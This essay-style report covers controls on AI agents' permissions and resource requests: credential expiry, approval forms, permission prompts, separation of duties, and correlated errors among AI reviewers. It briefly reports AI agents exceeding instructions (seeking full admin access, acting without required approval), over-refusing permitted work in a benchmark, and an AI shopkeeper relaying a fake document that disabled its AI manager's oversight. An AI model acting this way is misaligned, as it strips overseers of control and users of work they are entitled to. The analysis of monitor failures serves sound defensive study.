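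A fixed end date suits agents better than an inactivity rule like NLR's, because it applies no matter how often the agent logs in. NIST observes that organizations commonly deploy short-lived agents without realizing that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

Expiry dates limit permissions effectively only if renewal involves a real decision. An agent that follows procedure will submit the correct renewal form on time for as long as it runs. If the system renews permissions automatically, the expiry date does very little. Renewal is also separate from removing rights that an agent has stopped using.

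Revoking access is more complicated when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that can cancel one link in a network of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent route to it remains valid. This prevents one sponsor from interrupting another's work, but a sponsor who cancels a delegation needs to see the other routes, or they may wrongly believe that the agent has lost its access.

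A fixed 30-day permission also stays in force if the agent's model changes on the second day. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to evidence about its current state, such as tests of the version now running. When the model, tools, memory or surroundings change, the system checks whether that evidence still applies and recalculates what the agent may do, within a maximum that a person has set. If the result differs, the system raises a version number and rejects actions it approved under the old one.

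In Shajari's example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. The order then needs new approval, even though the agent and the written policy haven't changed. The approach depends on someone noticing the relevant changes and knowing which evidence they affect. The tests covered only simulated trading.

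When a new version replaces an agent, it should have to qualify for its permissions again, but the count of what the organization has granted should carry over. If the count were reset, every upgrade would erase the history that a reviewer needs.

### What exists in late 2026

Some products already give agents separate identities. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives agents their own entries in an organization's directory and lets administrators record a sponsor. Several agent identities can come from one template, called a blueprint, which could help a reviewer recognize them as related. An Nvidia platform combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, 2026). To total the resources an agent has acquired, somebody still has to connect its directory entry to the purchasing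 and compute records.

Standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for November 10, reports that NIST's concept paper on the subject drew more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned. A week later, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the project page of NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments ahead of a draft project description. In September, NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They help prevent someone else from using an agent's token, which is a different problem from an agent using its own token too often.

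Delegation chains are the least mature part. In March, *AIP* reported that the two main protocols for connecting agents, MCP (to tools) and A2A (to other agents), had no mechanism to verify a delegating agent's authority or record the delegation. MCP does, however, use the established OAuth standard for authorization. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that methods for narrowing authority at every step, and for letting anyone in a chain verify where it came from, had not reached production. Research since then has added designs and tests, including Zhu and Wang's in October, but little evidence from organizations that use them.

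Large institutions also have difficulty keeping a single list of agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents. NIST's planned project will initially cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the organization has more control over them, and will leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

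## What an approver can learn from a single request

An approver who knows which agent filed a request usually also sees the amount requested, a stated purpose and a project code. Better forms include a list of past grants. The approver has to infer from this information whether the task needs the resource.

### Form and purpose

An approver checks a request's form by comparing it with the written rules, and its purpose by judging whether the need is real and whether the amount fits that need.

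An approver can easily see that 900 GPU-hours is below a limit of 1,000, but to judge whether the job needs 900 or only 400, they have to know the size of the dataset, the speed of the code and roughly how many runs will fail. They can use the accounting system to confirm that a project code is open and has money left, but not that the hours will go to that project. Past grants are the most useful item because they come from the organization's own records. Even so, the 14th form in the invented data-cleaning example looked wrong only when compared with both a running total and an independent estimate.

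Software can fully check whether a request is properly filled out, and an agent that follows procedure will pass that check every time. People forget signatures and enter the wrong codes, and these mistakes may prompt an approver to look harder at the rest of the request. Approvers will see fewer such mistakes in requests from agents.

An approver can spot excess in a single request if the need is already on record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer could compare the instruction with the access the agent was about to obtain, and it blocked the action because the role went far beyond the instruction. On many request forms, the agent supplies both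 the need and the amount, so an approver can't make this comparison from the form alone.

### Justifications that cost nothing to write

A written justification used to be some evidence of need, partly because it took effort. An employee who wanted a few spare hours might not bother to invent a page of reasons. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often a convincing page accompanies a real need than a false one:

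odds of real need after reading = odds before × (share of needed requests with a convincing page ÷ share of unneeded requests with one).

Suppose that 80% of requests are for something the task needs, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of the needed requests and 45% of the unneeded ones come with a convincing justification, reading one doubles the odds that the request is needed to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If an agent writes a convincing justification for every request, the probability stays at 80% after the approver reads it. This can happen even when the agent is honest, because an agent that asks for more than it needs out of caution will also write a good justification for the excess.

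A justification is still useful if it contains facts that someone can check. If one GPU cleans 12 records a second, 39 million records will take about 900 GPU-hours, and an approver can check the record count against the dataset and the speed against the log of an earlier run. Short fields for such numbers would probably help an approver more than a free-text box, but an approver with a long queue may not have time to check them.

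According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The engineers withhold the agent's own prose, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the output of the agent's tools. A version that included both did worse on a test set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Because the engineers added both at once, this doesn't show how much of the difference came from persuasion. They suspect that a shorter transcript is also easier to read.

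The reviewer still missed 17% of the 52 actions in that set. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A manager who approves one request and assumes the approval also covers the next few makes a similar mistake.

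### The same request in two settings

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested whether agents look up the facts that a request leaves out. Each of their 100 main tasks comes as a pair of simulated company settings. In one pair, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The recipient has passed verification in one setting and failed it in the other. The agent has to find this out from the company's records, because the request and everything else it sees at the start are the same. (In two older tasks, the wording differs slightly.)

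An agent passes a pair only if it does no harm in the setting where the rules forbid the request and completes the work without harm in the setting where they permit it. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero. Harm includes opening a protected record before the rules allow it, even if the agent then correctly refuses to pay.

The wording of two identical requests can't help an approver tell them apart. A program that judged only the text would give the same answer in both settings and so fail every pair, while one that guessed at random would get both right in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. An approver who sees only the form is in much the same position. If two projects file identical requests for 900 GPU-hours, the approver can't tell from the form which project has run out and which has 5,000 hours to spare.

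The results, in percent, cover 11 model configurations:

| Model | Pairs passed | Forbidden setting: opened protected records only | Forbidden setting: took a forbidden action | Permitted setting: completed the work | Permitted setting: refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 12.3 |
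| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 54.3 | 45.2 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 53.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8 | 16.7 | 8.1 | 52.2 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.5 | 59.0 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5 | 35.7 | 1.9 | 55.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7 | 24.7 | 16.7 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 63.1 | 32.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3 | 28.0 | 32.8 | 59.2 | 36.1 |

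The top two models are effectively tied, but they make opposite errors. Gemini 4 Neon completed most of the permitted work but often opened confidential records too early. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely did that but refused almost a third of legitimate requests. On the 42 tasks with restrictions on reading, Astra passed 72.2% of pairs and Neon passed 10.3%. On the other 58 tasks, Astra passed 50.9% and Neon passed 94.8%. The ranking depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

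Across all models, 78.3% of the violations in the forbidden settings were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence. In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a checklist of about sixty words that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but not the answers. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, rose to at least 97.2% for all four. The set is small, and they didn't test a general reminder to check authorization first, which might have worked as well.

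DeputyBench tests whether agents respect context when they act for someone else. It doesn't show whether human approvers would notice that an agent is asking for too much. In the benchmark, the deciding fact is nearly always in a record, but approvers often have no such record. A checklist could remind a manager to look up the estimate of need, but that helps only if someone has made one.

### How permission systems decide

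Many agents ask for permission as they work, and the software around them decides which requests reach a person. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own rules and tried out five commercial agents. In some systems, users describe the rules in ordinary language or choose from options like those on a phone, such as "always", "once" or "never". In others, users write structured rules or a program. Five of the systems predict the rules from context, such as the user's request, instead of asking for them.

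The systems also differ in how they catch violations. Some use conventional program code, which gives predictable results, and others use a second AI model as a judge. Only three ask the user to decide, and two of those then apply the answer automatically to later requests. The commercial agents relied much more on asking the user, and where they didn't ask, they tended to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot sometimes went ahead without asking even under a setting called "Needs approval". In one test it created an email draft and later said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt.

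Most of these designs compare an action with a policy, so they check form, sometimes in a very sophisticated way. MiniScope, which calculates the smallest set of privileges necessary, probably comes closest to checking purpose. Michael and Roesner's classification has no category for what an agent already holds, but they suggest that future systems should guard against agents using up people's tokens (the units in which AI use is metered) and funds on unintended tasks. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which makes it harder to keep cumulative holdings down.

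### Managers reviewing access rights

The best evidence on how people judge need comes from access reviews, in which managers decide which existing permissions employees still need. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about the difficulties of this work, which included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Reviewers need to understand a user's job, current rights and history. The researchers then built an interface that displayed such information and tested it against two commercial products with 340 participants. Participants using it were more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

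Company reviewers seldom remove access rights. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a company's reviewers revoked 1.2% of the rights they examined. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8% of rights in medium and large organizations are excessive. If that were true of the company in the case, its reviewers caught at most about one excessive right in 19. However, the specialists were judging organizations in general, and nobody measured the share of excessive rights at this company.

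Groll (2025), a doctoral dissertation on access rights, gives two reasons why reviewers lean toward approval. First, someone approved the right in the past, presumably for a reason. Second, an employee who wrongly loses a right can't work and complains the same day, while an unneeded right may never cause visible trouble. The second reason applies equally to new requests from agents, because a refusal can stop a project, while a few hundred surplus GPU-hours bother nobody.

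Reviewers do much better when someone tells them what the job requires. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 participants, mostly students, to review 160 access rights in an invented marketing department, using a page that described each team's work. Half of the rights were excessive. Participants averaged 22 minutes, about eight seconds per decision, and removed roughly three quarters of the excessive rights. The results don't predict how real reviews would go, because the participants knew much more about the department than a manager facing a list of cryptic permission names, and the share of excessive rights was unusually high. But the study suggests that a quick check of purpose can be worthwhile when the reviewer has a good description of the need.

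Making refusal the default was less successful. Participants whose screens had "reject" preselected kept fewer rights, but 22.9% of those they kept were excessive, compared with 21.0% in the group with no preselection. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can also fail. One specialist recalled a company that required a note on every decision, and one user filled each box with question marks. An AI reviewer under the same rule would write a tidy sentence every time, which would make inattention harder to spot.

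### Approval rates and planted requests

Coding agents require far more approval decisions than an annual access review. Anthropic's earlier post reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

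A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be sound. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are for something nobody needs, and that two approvers each approve 97% of the 1,000. One reads everything, refuses those 10 and sends back another 20 over smaller problems. The other refuses 30 at random, and has only about a one-in-four chance of stopping at least one of the 10.

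An organization can tell these approvers apart by planting requests to which it already knows the right answer. It might file a correctly completed form for 900 GPU-hours on behalf of a project that already has plenty, record the decision, and cancel any grant before it takes effect. The share of planted requests that an approver refuses estimates the share of real requests of that kind they would catch. The test should also include requests for things a project does need, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

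Estimating a catch rate precisely takes a fairly large number of planted requests. If approvers catch 7 of 50, their catch rate is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%. The result also applies only to the kind of excess that someone thought to plant.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading. But testers who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner, so some of the drop could reflect which testers got that far.

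Anthropic used the study to argue for replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so developers might take more care with their own code. But the planted commands were visibly dangerous. An unneeded but well-formed request for computing time has no such warning sign, and I expect approvers to miss it at least as often.

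Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans because they disagree about how to write the code. But a plan also comes up less often and shows what the whole job is for, which gives users something to judge. A company might likewise get more scrutiny from its approvers by asking them to set one compute budget for a task than by sending them 30 small requests.

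### What approval costs

Approvers can also do harm by delaying approvals. In an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021, *The allocation of authority in organizations*) shifted authority from the monitors who approve purchases to the procurement officers who make them. This alone lowered prices by about 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where monitors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year.

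VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, concludes that checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It favors giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

The experiment concerned people buying goods for public offices, and a lower price doesn't show that an office needed what it bought. Its lesson about delay may still apply to agents. If approvals take two weeks, an agent with a deadline has a good reason to request more than it needs at the start, so a slow check can cause some of the excess it was supposed to prevent. For access rights, it may often be better to grant requests quickly and check them later, because an organization can withdraw access but can't recover used compute hours.

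## Separating the requester from the approver

An organization can avoid relying on one person's judgment by requiring a second person's approval. Banks and armies have long called this the two-man rule, and most companies apply it to purchases, so that whoever orders a laptop can't also approve the order and pay the supplier. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, brought the idea into computer security as "separation of privilege". They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Their wording, which Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, allows an organization to give the keys to two programs or two people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

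In 1987, Clark and Wilson explained why businesses depend on separating duties. A computer can check that its records agree, but it usually can't check whether the goods are in the warehouse. If different people record the order, the delivery and the payment, their entries should agree only when the entries are accurate, unless the people are conspiring or have made the same mistake.

### Dividing a purchase

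Suppose a company divides the purchase of a server into ordering, approving, receiving and paying. It wants at least three people to take part, and the person who orders the server must not pay for it. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) uses a similar purchase, taken from Clark and Wilson, to compare two ways of enforcing such rules.

Under static separation, the company decides in advance who holds which permission. Ana can order, Ben can pay, and nobody holds both permissions. Under dynamic separation, the software keeps a history of each purchase. Ana may hold both permissions, but once she has ordered a server, she can't pay for it. She can still pay for a server that Ben ordered. Dynamic separation suits small teams, where people need to cover for each other.

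Static separation can fail when people change jobs. If Ben places an order on Monday and moves to the payments desk on Tuesday, he can pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest clearing open orders before a permission changes, or keeping a history of those orders. An employee might change jobs every few years, but a company can reassign an agent several times a day. Dynamic separation is therefore the better choice for agents, provided the agent's history carries over from one account to the next.

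Some access systems use the name "dynamic separation" for a weaker rule, which prevents a user from having two conflicting roles active in the same login session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can still do one step in each of two sessions. The rule therefore doesn't require a second person.

Dividing the steps of a purchase among different parties works well against false records, as does the three-way match between order, receipt and invoice. This division is less effective against excess acquisition, because approval is the only step that involves checking whether the purchase is needed.

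### How many people a task requires

Li and colleagues say a task requires at least *k* people if no group of *k* − 1 users together holds all the permissions for it. In one of their examples, Alice can receive goods and authorize payment, while Bob can place orders and match invoices. Together they could complete a purchase, which violates a rule requiring at least three people. Checking each person's permissions separately would not reveal the violation, because neither could complete a purchase alone.

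The number of groups to check grows quickly as the rule requires more people. In a company with 1,000 users, a two-person rule requires checking 1,000 individuals, a three-person rule 499,500 pairs, and a six-person rule about 8.25 trillion groups of five. Cleverer methods can skip many of these groups, but Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the company. They showed this by converting a well-known hard problem, set covering, into a question about permissions. Set covering asks whether a given number of sets can together include every item on a list.

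Companies often use a shortcut and declare certain roles mutually exclusive. It is easy to check whether anyone holds two exclusive roles, but much harder to check whether a list of exclusions guarantees that completing the task takes the required number of people. The second problem is coNP-complete even for a two-person rule. If one role already contains every permission for the task, no list of exclusions will help.

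The difficulty is manageable in practice. Most rules require two or three people, few enough to check directly, and Li and colleagues note that existing software for logic problems handles many of the harder cases well. Agents pose a bigger problem because an access system counts each account as a user. An agent and two sub-agents with their own accounts could therefore satisfy a three-user rule among themselves. To prevent this, a company could require the accounts to have different sponsors.

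### The chance that both approvers miss

Suppose that each of two approvers misses a bad request with probability *m*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss requests independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The m² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from whatever causes the approvers to fail together. The results below are for approvers who each miss 20% of bad requests.

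| Correlation | Calculation | Both miss | Bad requests that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% | 200 |

One approver alone would let 200 improper requests through. A second approver whose errors are independent of the first's would stop 160 of those, while one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's would stop only 80. In general, the benefit of the second approver is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two approvers' errors.

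The formula can also describe a requester and an approver, if the agent judges its own request before filing it. If the agent wrongly concludes that it needs the resource, the approver will miss the error with probability m + r(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that is 60%, so an approver who catches 80% of bad requests overall would catch only 40% of those the agent honestly misjudged.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for approvers with different miss rates:

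p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two people must both approve a request, the share of bad requests that gets through can't exceed the lower of their individual approval rates for bad requests. Adding a careless approver to a careful one therefore can't let more bad requests through, as long as the careful one doesn't relax. But a second approver also refuses some good requests. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, independently, the pair will refuse 9.75%.

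People who conspire raise the correlation on purpose. Fraud by groups also tends to cause larger losses. In a 2026 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more.

### Laboratory tests with two officials

The four-eyes principle, a common anti-corruption measure, requires at least two people to handle a piece of business. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich, who played a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of experimental money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could do the briber a favor, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. A selfish official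 would keep the bribe and do nothing, but doing the favor could encourage more bribes in later rounds.

Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If the chat didn't lead to agreement, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

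Lone officials completed 25% of possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If each member had been willing 25% of the time and had decided independently, pairs would have completed about 6%.

The veto failed because officials talked each other out of using it. When members of a pair disagreed at first, the deal still went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Of the 132 statements Schikora counted in the chats, about 56% argued for a strategy that would earn the officials more, and only 12% cited the harm to others.

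Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) got a more favorable result with a different design, in which two people on the briber's side had to agree before paying a bribe. This reduced bribes in a repeated game but made no difference in a game played once. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, observes that participants in this experiment couldn't communicate, whereas Schikora's could. Participants could also communicate in a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany, where deciding in groups of three likewise failed to reduce corruption.

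Horten tested communication directly, with 177 people at the University of Passau. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and it took effect only if both accepted. Half a minute of chat between the officials hardly changed how often each one accepted (50% without chat, 52% with it), but it raised the share of bribes that both accepted from 25% to 41%. In the formula, the correlation between their decisions rose from about 0 to about 0.6. The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because this was a student's seminar paper and the participants played for snacks. Still, the pattern would explain why Schikora's pairs did so badly.

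Unlike an official who takes a bribe, an approver who passes an unneeded request may not know that anything is wrong. The experiments therefore apply most directly when both parties gain from approval. A manager whose bonus depends on the project that would receive the compute is in roughly that position. Companies can at least have two approvers record their decisions before discussing them, which is easy to enforce when the approvers are software.

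### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI approvers can make highly correlated errors without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore miss fewer bad requests but be more likely to miss the same ones.

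The 60% figure isn't a value for *r*, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

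n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes, which for this panel is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46.

If two approvers each miss 20% of bad requests and their misses are correlated at r = 0.39, about 10% of bad requests will get past both. Adding a second AI approver therefore halves the number that get through, but the remaining 10% is two and a half times the 4% a company would expect if it assumed the misses were independent.

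Adding more approvers helps less than these pairwise figures imply. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 models on two sets of questions, close to Kohli's figure. Chen then gave 330 math problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Some problems are apparently hard for every model. If some unneeded requests are also hard for every model to recognize, adding more AI approvers won't catch them.

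A majority vote can do worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a panel of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly by majority vote, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A rule that lets any one approver block a request would make better use of such a panel, but it would also wrongly refuse many more requests.

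Buying the second model from another company is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the same models, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, which can happen when a less correlated partner also makes more mistakes.

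*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between models and measuring it again after every model update. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 38 models. Groups chosen for measured differences in their output gave the same wrong answer less often than groups of similar ability.

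A company can measure the correlation on its own requests by giving both approvers the same set of planted requests. If each approver misses 20 out of 100, and 11 of those are missed by both, the correlation is (0.11 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.44. An estimate from only 100 requests is rough, but it would be more relevant than one from a grammar or math test.

### Models that favor their own work

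An AI approver may also favor requests written by a similar model. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models acting as judges prefer their own text. If this carries over to request forms, an agent's justification would be most persuasive to an approver that runs on the same model.

A model that grades other models can appear to favor them when it shares their mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same error. Hiding which model wrote an answer or rewriting the text in a neutral style might reduce a preference for familiar prose, but neither would correct a mistake that both models make.

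Correlated errors matter for need estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

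Suppose a job needs 12,000 GPU-hours and an agent estimates 24,000. If compute estimates behaved like the Fermi estimates, with no general tendency to run high or low, a second estimate from the same model would average about 22,500, and one from a different model about 18,000. A manager who saw 24,000 and 22,500 would reasonably feel reassured, although both are about double the real need. Larger models may do better, particularly with access to logs from past jobs. But an estimate from another copy of the requester's model shouldn't count as coming from "someone other than the requester".

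### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic has tried putting one AI in charge of another's spending. In Project Vend, which it ran with the AI safety company Andon Labs, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius worked alone at first, and the shop did poorly. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and, The Decoder reported, approved strategies.

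Under Seymour, the new manager, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity probably took another form. Counting only discounts would have overstated the new manager's success.

The shop became profitable, but Seymour may not have been the reason. Anthropic had also switched to newer models, opened more locations and given Claudius better tools, including payment links that let it collect payment before ordering goods. Anthropic did not run a comparison shop with the same improvements but no manager. It concluded that two agents running on the same model shared the same blind spots. An agent called Clothius, which handled merchandise, was more useful because it had a clearly separate job.

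Seymour also depended on Claudius for information. While Wall Street Journal reporters were testing the shop, Claudius passed on a fake document in which the company's board appeared to suspend Seymour's power to approve spending. Seymour accepted the document after discussing it with Claudius, and the shop started giving everything away. A record of board decisions that neither agent could edit would have been a better check than asking Claudius.

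### With AI in one role or both

When both the requester and the approver are AI, separation still protects against many single failures. A stolen password or a software fault in one account isn't enough to obtain a resource, and the requesting agent can't approve its own request. The approver doesn't need good judgment for this, and a simple program that compares cumulative holdings with a budget would do.

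Separation is less reliable as a check on need, and using a different model as the approver only partly fixes that. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that however many models review a piece of software, they all judge it against a specification they didn't write. Similarly, if the request form understates what a project already holds, every approver who reads only the form will start from the wrong number. The approver therefore needs an estimate of what the project requires and its own access to the records of past grants and use.

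A human approver brings a different background and can phone the project lead to ask what the compute is for. People's errors probably overlap less with a model's than another model's do, though Kohli measured only how much people agree with each other. The weak point is attention. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people missed 86.4% and the automated reviewer missed 11%. If their misses were independent, requiring both to approve would let through

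0.864 × 0.11 = 9.5%.

Adding the reviewer would greatly improve on the human alone, but once the reviewer is in place, adding the human would only reduce misses from 11% to 9.5%. The testers were responding to a stream of prompts, so this small gain reflects a poor use of people more than people's ability to review. A manager who sets one compute budget for the whole task can also set it before seeing the agent's argument.

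When a busy manager reads an AI summary of each request instead of the full file, the human review can lose much of its independence. Suppose an AI approver and a manager who reads the full file each miss 20% of bad requests independently, so 4% get past both. Now suppose the manager reads only a summary by the same AI model, and it omits every problem the AI approver missed. The manager can't catch those problems, so all 20% get through, even though the records still show two approvals.

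This is the worst case. The manager may still notice a problem if the summary includes a suspicious figure, even if the model saw nothing wrong with it. A company can make this more likely by having ordinary software copy the important figures from company records. For a request from the data-cleaning agent, these would be the hours already granted, the hours used and the independent estimate. The manager could then read the AI's summary after seeing these figures, or skip it.

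## Finding requests shaped to fit approval limits

Requests below an approval limit usually don't reach a second approver, who therefore can't question them. In a split purchase, someone divides one need into several requests, each below the limit. Each request can look formally valid even where the organization forbids splitting, so finding a split purchase requires comparing requests with one another.

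### $40 million in orders under $10,000

Jamie Petrone was the director of finance and administration for the emergency medicine department at Yale's medical school. She could make and authorize purchases below $10,000, but larger ones needed additional approval. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Connecticut (*Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty*), she began ordering electronics for resale in 2013 or earlier. She or her staff bought them from Yale's vendors in orders below the limit, and she stated on Yale's forms that the electronics were for particular medical studies or other needs. She shipped them to an out-of-state business, which resold them and paid a company of hers. Yale lost about $40.5 million.

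A loss that size would take more than 4,050 orders of less than $10,000 each, or roughly nine a week until the scheme ended in August 2021. The thefts grew over time. *The Yale Med School Fraud* (Segal, 2022) puts the 2013 total at $82,825, while *Former School of Medicine administrator sentenced to nine years in prison* (Yale Daily News) reports that almost $25.5 million of the loss came in fiscal years 2019 to 2022.

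Ordinary checks had little chance of stopping these orders. Petrone could both place and approve orders below the limit by herself. The vendors were real and the goods arrived, so a three-way match of order, receipt and invoice would have found nothing wrong. The stated purposes were false, but Petrone forged some of the evidence for them. In January 2018, for example, she edited an employee's email so that it seemed to ask for 50 iPads.

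Michigan Public's *A former Yale employee admits she stole $40 million in electronics* (2022), drawing on court records, reports that the volume of Petrone's orders attracted attention at Yale in June 2020. She explained that her department was updating its computers, and the scheme continued for another 14 months. It ended after an anonymous tip about "suspiciously high volumes of computer equipment". Yale's auditors then reviewed her purchase orders and emails, and the university gave their findings to law enforcement.

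The question in June 2020 was the right one, but the person whose orders were in doubt was the one who answered it. Calling the researchers supposedly running the studies, or counting the tablets in the department, would have tested that answer. An AI agent's explanation would need the same kind of check.

### Adding up requests over a rolling window

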